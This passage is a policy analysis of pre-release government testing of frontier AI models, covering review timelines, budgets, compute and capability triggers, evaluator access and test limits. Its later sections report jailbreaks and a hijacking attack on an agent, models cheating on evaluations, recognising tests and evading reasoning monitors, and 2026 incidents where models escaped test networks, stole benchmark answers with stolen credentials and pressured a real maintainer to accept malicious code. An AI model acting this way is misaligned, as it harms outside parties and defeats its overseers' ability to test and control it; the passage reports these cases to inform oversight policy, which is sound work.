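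Suppose the company cooperates, and in late January testers find a jailbreak that makes the model write working attacks on hospital software. If the company has signed the Code, it must judge the finding against its own framework. It could tighten the filters, restrict the model to vetted users or postpone the launch. If it went ahead with the launch on March 1, the AI Office might not learn of the problem until that day. The Commission could later order the company to withdraw the model, but judging by its first months of enforcement, it probably wouldn't do so quickly.

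Under the executive order, federal testers would tell the company their findings, and the company would decide what to do. Under Warner's September bill, if the board found the jailbreak on February 14, 30 days into its review, the company would have only 15 days to fix it and get the fix checked. The board could stop the unrepaired model only if the model failed an enforceable standard the board had already written. The July bill wouldn't require government approval or force the company to fix anything, according to King & Spalding.

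The consequences of a late review depend on the rules. The EU doesn't require a government review before release, but an outside evaluator might need more time. The Code's exceptions don't cover that case, so the company might have to postpone the release. Under the executive order, the period for government access ends when the partners get the model, even if the testers haven't finished. Warner's September bill guarantees the board 45 days, but the reported terms don't require the company to wait for a result. OpenAI's blueprint expressly lets a developer proceed when a review is late.

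| | EU Act and Code of Practice | Executive Order 14409 | Warner's September bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Covers the example because of its training compute | Covers it if its cyber abilities pass the classified threshold | Would probably cover it as a frontier model |
| Who tests | The developer and outside evaluators; the AI Office may also test | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | The AI Safety Board, which gets access to the model |
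| When | During development, with a report by March 1 | For up to 30 days from January 2 | From January 15 at the latest |
| After a bad result | The developer decides under its own framework; the Commission can later restrict or withdraw the model | The developer decides, though officials may use other laws | The board can act if the model breaks a standard it has already set |

### How many reviews would run at once

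The average number of reviews under way equals the number that start each day multiplied by their length in days. If the government reviewed 30 releases a year, about 1.2 reviews would be under way at any time if each took the 14 days that some in the industry wanted, 2.5 if each took 30 days, 3.7 if each took 45 days, and 7.4 if each took the 90 days in the May draft.

These figures are illustrative, because nobody outside the government knows how many models would cross the classified threshold, but 30 a year is plausible. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs, so 30 a year would mean each lab releasing a model about every two months. In the debate over the May draft, Neil Chilson counted six models in three months, or 24 a year. Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 came out at a similar pace, within about six weeks in June and July. By the autumn ENISA was already testing a newer OpenAI model,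 GPT-6 Astra. A cyber-only trigger might exclude Kimi K3, but the total would rise quickly if every significant update needed its own review.

An agency can't plan for the average alone. Suppose it has enough people for four reviews at once and releases arrive at random. The number of reviews under way then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent events. With 30-day reviews, the agency would have more than four to do about 10% of the time. With 45-day reviews, that rises to about 31%, so making reviews 50% longer would roughly triple the time the agency spent overloaded. Real releases probably cluster more than random ones would, because companies often time theirs to answer a rival's.

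### Budgets and staff

Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, while the Associated Press gives $10 million. If CAISI spent all of its budget on 30 reviews and nothing on standards or research, each review would get between about $330,000 and $500,000. The June draft of the Great American AI Act proposed $300 million over fiscal years 2027 to 2029, an average of $100 million a year, or about $3.3 million per review. It would also have let CAISI pay "critical technical experts" more than the normal government limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The higher pay could matter as much as the larger budget, because CAISI competes with AI companies for the same people.

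CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, less than two years after its first agreements with developers, which is close to the pace the example requires. But the total includes models that were already public and doesn't show how deep each evaluation went. Some of the work was clearly useful. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) notes that CAISI's tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models found vulnerabilities that the companies later patched.

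The Associated Press comparison implies a budget of about $80 million for UK AISI. In the EU, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. If a serious review needed ten people full-time (an invented figure), 3.7 simultaneous reviews would occupy 37 of those 40. The EU could not copy Warner's September bill without hiring many more people.

Extra funding would take time to have an effect. Khan notes that the U.S. government lacks a workable way to share its classified knowledge with the people who test models. Testers would need security clearances, and agencies would have to agree on who may see which information. Khan still thinks that, with so few frontier labs, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

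### Products that reached Europe late

Opponents of stricter rules warn that companies will release products late or only in other markets. Companies have already done both in Europe. Google opened its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information. Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in June 2024, when the same regulator objected to its plan to train on users' posts, and launched a limited version in March 2025. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, reached iPhones in the EU about five months later than in the United States. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to work with competitors' products. Meta also kept some Llama models that handle images out of the EU and called European regulation unpredictable.

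European users therefore waited between two and nine months for some products, which is a real disadvantage. But none of these companies was waiting for a safety test under the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. The companies cited privacy and competition law. They also have an interest in blaming regulators for delays that may have other causes, such as unfinished translations.

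The U.S. directive against Fable 5 caused the clearest interruption for European users in 2026. ENISA also waited a long time for Mythos 5, but not because the EU required the model to be tested.

### China's filing rules and the race argument

Senator Cruz described AI as an economic and ideological race with China when he blocked Warner's bill, according to Roll Call. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, fears that reviews would make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, accepts some review but wants it done within "a few days or a few weeks".

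China also has checks before release. Its 2023 rules, as Carvao describes them, apply to generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, a provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. Many of the risks are political, such as undermining the socialist system.

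China's regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so compulsory filing hasn't stopped Chinese companies from launching products. This weakens the claim that any check before release would give China the lead. However, a test for forbidden political content is much easier to repeat than a test for new hacking abilities, so the Chinese experience is a poor guide to how long an American review would take. The rules cover services offered to the public in China, so a laboratory that only publishes its weights may not need to file.

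A fixed waiting period also does limited harm in a race with foreign companies. With a 45-day wait, customers would get each American model later, but companies could still release as many each year. They could also use a new model for their own research during the review, so work on the next one needn't slow down. They would lose sales to a foreign rival only if its model was less than 45 days behind theirs or better for some customers. The evaluators found that Kimi K3 was well below the frontier in hacking, which suggests a gap of more than 45 days, at least in that field. Reviews with no fixed end are a greater danger because companies can't plan around them.

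Unclear rules also cause problems. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), a letter to the administration published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand, argues that clear standards would preserve "incentives to build and use trusted American models". Fable 5 became unavailable without warning, so a foreign customer choosing between an American model and a Chinese one has reason to care about such standards.

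### The cost of waiting and the cost of preparing evidence

Waiting for federal testing loses a developer money only if its model is otherwise ready to release. In the example, the company would spend much of January training the model to refuse dangerous requests and preparing its servers. If federal testers worked at the same time, their 30 days might cost the company nothing. But they would be testing unfinished safeguards, and waiting for the final ones might delay the launch.

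Preparing evidence costs money even when it causes no delay. A company must design tests, pay outside evaluators, write reports and assign engineers to answer questions, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. Much of this cost is the same for large and small companies, and Khan compares it to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier. The EU Code, the American state laws and CAISI's agreements also use different definitions, thresholds and report formats, so a company selling in both markets may have to present the same test results several times. A common format would save work without weakening any test, while a shorter review would not reduce this cost.

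Supporters of testing reply that a failed release also causes delays. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, and each of those days probably hurt customers who had already built products on it more than a later launch would have. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could cause much longer interruptions. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), the company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent.

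This reply is weak if only time is considered. Waiting 30 days before every release takes longer than an 18-day shutdown, even if every unreviewed model would otherwise be shut down. If each failure led to a 135-day suspension, the combined length of a provisional and a final order under the FRONTIER Act, review would save time only if it prevented a failure in more than about two of every nine releases. The case for review is stronger if it mostly runs alongside other work, or if a failed release harms people outside the company. Preventing that harm, which a count of lost days leaves out, is the main reason for review.

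Fable 5 also complicates the case for testing, because the U.S. government had tested it before release and still shut it down. A longer review might have found the jailbreak behind the shutdown, but the company would still have needed to know which findings were serious enough to take a model off the market.

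## Which triggers pick out the right models

An agency's workload depends on its trigger as much as on the length of its reviews. The trigger has to pick out dangerous models early enough for someone to act, and applying it has to take much less work than a full evaluation. Existing laws and proposals use five kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | What it measures | When it can be known | How a developer can avoid it | Who can check it |
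|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The arithmetic used to train a model | Before training | Copy a stronger model's outputs, or rely on more computation at use | A regulator with chip records or design details; perhaps cloud companies |
| Measured capability | What a model can do in tests | Late in training or afterwards | Hide abilities, or test weakly | Anyone with a good test and access to the model |
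| Developer size | Revenue or spending | From the company's accounts | Release the model through a smaller company | Financial auditors |
| Intended use | The purpose the developer states | During design | Describe the product narrowly | A regulator that compares the description with actual sales |
| Events | Incidents and large changes | When planning a change, or after an incident | Keep an incident quiet, or split up a change | A regulator, helped by victims and whistleblowers |

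### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or parts of words. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each one.

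A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well below the 10^26 in several American bills.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, counts only these active parameters. If the example model had a trillion parameters but used 200 billion at a time, counting all of them would give a figure five times too high. The study also checks the formula against a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below the detailed calculation's 4.06 × 10^25.

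A regulator can check the figure against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the developer achieved. The training run in the example would take 8,000 chips about 65 days if each could do 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40% of that speed. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates so that the regulator can question a large gap between them. Cloud companies could confirm the chip time without seeing the model's design, but it is unclear whether EU law lets the regulator demand their records.

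The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept an error of up to 30% in compute estimates. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25 and crossed the threshold.

Erben and colleagues think developers typically know one to three weeks before the main training run starts that a model will cross a threshold. But nobody can test an untrained model, so a notice at that stage mainly helps an agency plan its staffing.

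### What the estimate misses

Applying the formula only to a model's initial training leaves out later training, such as practice on coding problems. The EU's total includes that later training. The European Commission also counts the computation used to generate private training data, including data the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts.

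Even a complete total of training compute can understate a model's ability, because later training can add a lot of ability with little computation. Erben and colleagues warn that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept improving the same base model this way. In 2025 they saw no sign of this, although the link between compute and ability had already weakened.

Training compute also excludes the computation used to run the model after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer or makes several attempts, so a customer with a large budget may get abilities that the training figure doesn't reflect.

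The biggest gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A stronger model with 500 billion active parameters generated a trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token, which adds 10^24. The total is 2.8 × 10^24, less than a third of the EU threshold. The Commission's guidelines don't count the compute used to train the stronger model, even if that was 10^26 FLOP. They also exclude compute used to generate publicly accessible data, so publishing the trillion tokens would lower the total to 1.8 × 10^24. Distilled models are usually weaker than the originals, but one could still have abilities that only the leading models had a year earlier.

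Compute can also flag harmless models. The guidelines use 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, but they give the example of a weather model that used ten times as much compute and clearly isn't general-purpose.

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, criticises the EU's reliance on a single compute threshold as a significant departure from technology-neutral law. Erben and colleagues argue in effect that no other measure available before release works better. These positions are compatible if regulators use compute only to choose which models to examine more closely. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends using compute this way because better data and algorithms can also make a model more capable.

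### How quickly fixed thresholds go out of date

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, about a year and a half after a threshold is set at the level of the largest run, the largest runs will use ten times that much compute, and the threshold will be too low to mark the frontier.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would pass each threshold. They projected the total computing power available for AI, estimated the share that would go to training, and divided it among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

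| Training compute | Models by April 2025 | Forecast for end of 2026 | Forecast for end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

The counts for 2020 to 2023 fell within the method's ranges, but this is a weak check because Kumar and Manning built the method using data from those years. Their database covers only notable models, which probably makes the forecasts too low, but some of the models will never be sold in Europe. Even the low end of the 2026 range would be more models than the AI Office's 40 safety staff could examine closely.

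France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise the threshold and ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). As of April, it had not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

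Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which would remove the example model from the category. They want the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, a number chosen partly to suit the regulator's capacity. There is little agreement on where danger begins. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements and finds that their limits for banning a training run range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. One proposal adds a separate, lower limit for later training.

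### Testing a model to learn whether it needs a test

A capability trigger selects models by the dangerous things they can do. It could cover a small distilled model that can write working attacks and exempt a much larger one that can't. The problem is that someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires a test. There are three ways around this, but each gives the developer a chance to make its model look weaker than it is.

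One possible trigger is a short screening test. Every new model might be given a day of automated hacking and biology tasks, and only those that score above a cut-off would get a full review. A developer that wants to avoid the review can train the model to fail the tasks or hand over a version that refuses them. Keeping the tasks secret and testing a version without refusals make this harder, but the government then needs a day's access to every new model.

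The developer could instead report its own results. This costs the government little, and the developer has usually run many tests already. But a developer that never looks for an ability can truthfully report that it found none, so a penalty for false statements isn't enough. The law would also have to specify the tests and the effort required, and officials would need to repeat some of the tests.

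A developer can forecast a planned model's test scores before training it by training a series of smaller models, plotting how their scores rise with compute, and extending the curve. This works best for abilities that improve smoothly, and it can miss abilities that appear suddenly or come from later training. The developer also chooses the tests and the curve, and it has less work to do if the forecast is low.

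The EU allows such forecasts when a developer argues that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk category. The European Commission limits the incentive problem by putting the burden of proof on the developer and keeping the developer's duties in force while officials decide. If officials accept the argument and the facts later change substantially, the developer must notify them again. A developer can't escape the category by promising good safeguards, which is sensible because safeguards are one of the things an evaluation should check.

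Whoever writes the test has a lot of power over what the law covers. Khan warns that a neutral law that relies on industry-written benchmarks is in effect an industry regime. Government staff could use the developers' expertise and still make the final decision on the tasks and the cut-off.

### Developer size and intended use

Revenue and spending are easy to verify without access to a model, but they are a better guide to which developers can afford auditors and long reports than to which models need testing. A small company can release a dangerous distilled model, and a very large one can release a harmless translation tool. A big developer could also avoid a revenue trigger by releasing a model through a subsidiary with no sales, unless the law adds up the revenue of the whole group.

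Intended use works well as a trigger for a hiring tool, whose clear purpose a regulator can compare with the company's advertising. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that purpose is harder to determine for general-purpose models and agents. A trigger based on stated purpose also misses criminal misuse, as the EU's high-risk rules do.

### Incidents and changes to a model

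An incident gives officials evidence from real conditions, but that evidence comes too late to protect the first victims. Khan points out that a duty to report incidents also leaves a gap for open models, because developers can't observe what happens with downloaded copies.

A large change to a model can trigger a review before anyone is hurt, but the law has to define "large". The EU's definition depends on who makes the change. Under the one-third rule, another company could normally use up to 6 × 10^24 FLOP to retrain the example model without becoming the provider of a new one. If the company can't find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model, the European Commission substitutes a third of the 10^25 threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a company with less information about this model would face a stricter limit.

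The Commission chose a fraction because the same retraining takes more computation on a larger model. A fixed limit would catch routine work on large models and miss major changes to small ones. But the fraction is so high that the rule had little immediate effect. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the AI Office assumed that no existing modification would bring a company under the systemic-risk duties.

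Some of the most worrying changes, such as training away a model's refusals, need far less computation, and giving a model new tools may take no training at all. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes measuring the change in behaviour directly, by comparing the two versions' abilities or their answers to individual questions. A tester could put the same 1,000 questions to both and count the changed answers, which would quickly show that the refusals had gone. This extra test is inexpensive, but it won't help when an anonymous user modifies downloaded weights and tells nobody.

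When the original developer updates a model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, however large the update. The developer must keep assessing the risks but doesn't have to repeat the notification process. A scheme with government testing would also need a rule for which updates require a new test, such as those that greatly raise the model's screening score or give it access to powerful new tools.

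### An example with 40 releases

Suppose developers release 40 models a year and 4 of them are dangerous. A trigger catches three quarters of the dangerous models and wrongly flags a quarter of the other 36. The agency then reviews 12 models, 3 dangerous and 9 harmless, and misses 1 dangerous model.

Reviewing all 40 would take 28 more reviews to reach that one model. The June draft's funding would average $3.3 million per review at 30 reviews a year, and at that rate the 28 extra reviews would cost about $92 million. That could be worth spending to prevent a catastrophe, but only if the extra reviews were as thorough as the first 12.

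An agency with a fixed staff might review either all 40 models or only the 12 that the trigger selects, which include 3 of the 4 dangerous ones. If it reviews all 40, each review gets only 30% as much time. If a thorough review finds the danger 90% of the time and a rushed one finds it 60% of the time, the agency would find an average of 2.7 dangerous models by using the trigger and 2.4 by reviewing everything. Reviewing all 40 is better only if rushed reviews are more than three quarters as effective as thorough ones, because the trigger catches three quarters of the dangerous models.

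If a more precise trigger wrongly flagged a tenth of the harmless models instead of a quarter, the agency would need fewer than 7 reviews a year and would miss no more dangerous models than before. The agency could also check unflagged models at random. Reviewing 7 of the 28 would give it a one-in-four chance of picking the dangerous one, and developers could never be sure that avoiding the trigger would spare them a review.

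If developers learned to avoid the trigger and it caught only half of the dangerous models, the agency would miss 2 a year. It might not notice, because its workload would fall only from 12 reviews to 11. Random checks are the best way to detect this avoidance.

A miss is also harder to correct if the developer publishes the weights, so a lower cut-off for open-weight models makes sense even though it produces more false alarms.

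### Combining and updating triggers

Suppose the agency adds a second trigger that is just as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. The agency can review a model if either trigger flags it, or only if both do.

| Rule | Average reviews a year | Dangerous models missed a year |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 40 | 0 |
| One trigger | 12 | 1 |
| Either of two triggers | 19.5 | 0.25 |
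| Both triggers together | 4.5 | 1.75 |

In practice, the errors of different triggers are rarely independent. Compute and developer size both tend to miss cheap models from small companies, so combining them adds little. Compute and a screening test are a better pair, but if only models above a compute threshold take the test, the agency is in effect requiring both triggers, and a distilled model below the threshold is never tested. An agency can still cover such a model if it has the power to designate models below the threshold, as the Commission does, but officials need a reason to look at the model, such as a tip from a researcher or surprisingly high public test scores.

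A workable combination would use a compute threshold to trigger early notice, a short test to choose models for full review, and case-by-case designation to handle exceptions. A large change to a model, or an incident involving it, would prompt a reassessment of whether it needs full review. This would be more complicated than a single threshold, but a developer well below every threshold would have little to do.

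The compute threshold would also need regular updates. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing it twice a year. Better algorithms make smaller training runs dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold, while limited staff and better defences are reasons to raise it. Officials therefore need the power both to lower and to raise it, which the FRONTIER Act wouldn't give them. Training runs can last several months, so developers need notice of a change.

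Regulators could instead tie the threshold to the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering new models trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute would apply to a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. The agency would have a fairly steady workload, but it would need to know the size of the largest run, which a developer might keep secret.

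A moving threshold can also drop models that are still dangerous. If the largest training run grew from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise from 10^26 to 10^27, and a new model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would no longer be covered. If models of that size could help someone make a biological weapon before the change, they still could afterwards. For dangers like that, the screening test's cut-off should stay the same until defences improve, even if the compute threshold rises.

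## Whether tests before release find the dangers that matter

A trigger only determines which models are tested, and whether the testing protects anyone depends on what it can find. Government testers have repeatedly found flaws in OpenAI's products that the company then fixed, so testing does some good. But a test that finds no problems is much harder to interpret than one that does. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 also happened during tests, and a check at release would have come too late to prevent them or covered the wrong thing.

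### Flaws that government testers found

The best-documented American case concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and a computer on its user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI got early access to learn how the product worked, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two security flaws, which at first seemed useless because other protections blocked them. It got past those protections by adding a hijacking attack, which hides instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

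CAISI found them after release, and a review that ended at launch would have missed them, so this case supports continued testing more than it supports a release gate.

UK AISI started its work on biological misuse earlier. In May 2025 its team began attacking the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. OpenAI supplied prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the testers tried again, with meetings about once a week. The testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports, some describing settings that let harmful material in or out without alerting the monitors. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated methods and set off so many alerts that OpenAI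 would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before launch, often within hours. The jailbroken model seemed to keep its full ability on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

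OpenAI also spent over 700,000 GPU-hours searching for jailbreaks automatically. With the safeguards running, the best jailbreak it found initially let the model solve 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, and none after more fixes. Because that result covers only one jailbreak, it is weak evidence of what a skilled person would find next, and UK AISI's testers kept finding more.

Testers can also miss a flaw that outsiders find quickly. American and British evaluators tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but Amazon researchers still found a bypass, which led the government to act against the model three days after it came out. It's debatable whether this was a serious miss, because Anthropic later found that every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. CAISI tested the safeguards again before Fable 5 returned.

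### Whether a test has delayed a release

GPT-5.6 is the nearest thing to a known case of tests before release finding a danger that matters. OpenAI limited the model to roughly 20 partners while CAISI evaluated it, and chief executive Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve, according to Quartz (2026). The talks involved the commerce and treasury secretaries and the National Cyber Director. But the White House caused the 13-day delay by requesting the limited launch before the evaluation was complete. The testing probably influenced how the delay ended, though nobody has published a test result that explains any part of it.

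Government tests have more clearly changed what companies release. OpenAI altered GPT-5.6's safeguards before launch because of UK AISI's findings. There is no public record of a developer cancelling a release because of a government test, though a company that did so would have little reason to announce it.

### How a test can miss a danger

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability. When it fails, a dangerous model looks harmless. In a UK AISI test, GPT-5.5 didn't complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The Decoder reports that the model got stuck on the ordinary IT steps that come first. The result is therefore almost no evidence of whether the model could have attacked the control system if someone had helped it past those steps, as a criminal group might.

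Scores can also mislead because models cheat. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer by a shortcut may get credit for an ability it hasn't shown. Testers who don't read the records may also overlook the ability it used to cheat, such as breaking into the place where the answers are kept.

Evaluators also have little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most models. With one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only obvious flaws, because they have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that broke. But over 20 business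 days, the developer may change the model so much that the evaluators end up describing a version it never releases.

Developers keep changing models after release. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of two GPT-5.6 models, about a month after the originals. It kept the same safeguards, but the earlier jailbreak tests can't show how those safeguards perform with the new versions.

A developer may also release the final version without a government check, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 when UK AISI couldn't test the model's final safeguards. OpenAI said its outside testers had confirmed that these safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's word to rely on. That is slightly unfair to the private testers, though they were working for OpenAI.

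### What each level of access allows

The Code of Practice calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to the Code's wording on best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Suggested use |
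|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Basic facts, such as the standing instructions and a list of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see the probabilities behind the answers and the filters' responses, and retrain the model on their own examples | Also how the company ran its own tests and how well its filters work | Large jumps in capability |
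| AL3, white-box | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Also full test reports and records of attacks on the safeguards | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Black-box access can still be useful, especially if the developer supplies a version that doesn't refuse requests. Its main weakness is that evaluators can try only a tiny share of possible questions. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, while a product with millions of users would produce it regularly. With grey-box access, the evaluator could calculate the probability of that answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

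A model may refuse a task or do it badly even though it has the ability to do it well. Briefly retraining the model on similar tasks can bring out that ability, which gives testers a better idea of what an attacker could achieve with downloaded weights.

White-box access lets evaluators look for signs of deception or a hidden ability in the model's internal activity, even when neither appears in its answers. It also carries the greatest security risk, because an evaluator might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the weights on the developer's servers or having evaluators work on its premises.

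Their suggested uses imply that, under a mandatory scheme, a government that wants to block releases based on its tests should have the deepest access. The reported terms of Senator Warner's September bill provide only for "access", without specifying how deep.

More access can also make safeguards easier to break in tests than in real use. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and see the filters' verdicts in real time. Real attackers have none of this access, so a jailbreak that took the institute a few hours would probably take them longer.

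### Models that recognise tests

Models increasingly show signs of knowing when someone is testing them. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, found more such signs than before. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had seen a similar ability in GPT-6 Astra, though largely in tests that told the model to evade monitors.

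If a model shows fewer signs of recognising tests, it may be less aware of them or may only show its awareness less, as Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.6, pointed out. A model can also recognise a test without understanding its purpose. In one of Apollo's assessments, GPT-5.6 was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples.

A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly increase its chance of a clean result. UK AISI's sabotage study used 297 scenarios and found that no model started any sabotage. If a hypothetical model would misbehave in 5% of such situations in real use and couldn't tell that the scenarios were tests, its chance of a clean result in all 297 would be well below one in a million. If it recognised 90% of them as tests and behaved perfectly in those, the chance would rise to about 23%.

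Nobody has shown that any of the tested models behaves like this. The calculation shows only that adding scenarios doesn't help much if the model recognizes most of them as tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly acknowledges that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Evaluators can respond by looking inside the model and by building tests from records of real use, which makes the tests harder to tell apart from real use. Neither method is dependable yet. Models can also mistake a real situation for a test, which can be worse. In the summer of 2026, models attacked real targets while treating them as part of a test.

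### The 2026 incidents

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with the usual filters off. The test environment had no direct internet access, only an internal service for installing software packages. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved across OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and used stolen credentials and more unknown flaws to take the answers from its production database. OpenAI (2026) describes the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark. Both companies' security teams noticed the activity.

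The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a release check would never have applied to the prototype. CAISI examined GPT-5.6, but a model review doesn't normally cover the security of the developer's laboratory.

OpenAI's tests before release hadn't predicted an attack on this scale. In those tests, GPT-5.6 couldn't complete an attack on well-defended targets by itself. The stronger prototype may explain the difference. The tests did give one relevant warning, because GPT-5.6 went beyond users' requests more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

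By September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. According to Anthropic, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The company judged that the models had also discounted evidence that they were not in a simulation. To look for similar cases, it used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no others as serious.

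An OpenAI model made a similar error in tests run by Irregular, a security company. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and the model broke into the real site (OpenAI, 2026). A review of the finished model before release could not have prevented these break-ins, but someone checking the network settings could have done so in a few minutes.

Between July 25 and 28, the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its volunteer maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly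 avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The institute's staff had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, without telling them which other uses were off limits. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Those faults don't explain everything, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. Confusion about what was real doesn't explain everything either. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real", although the agent apparently still treated the developers as part of the exercise. When the institute replayed the scenario for its October analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated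 person didn't lower the rate of attacks.

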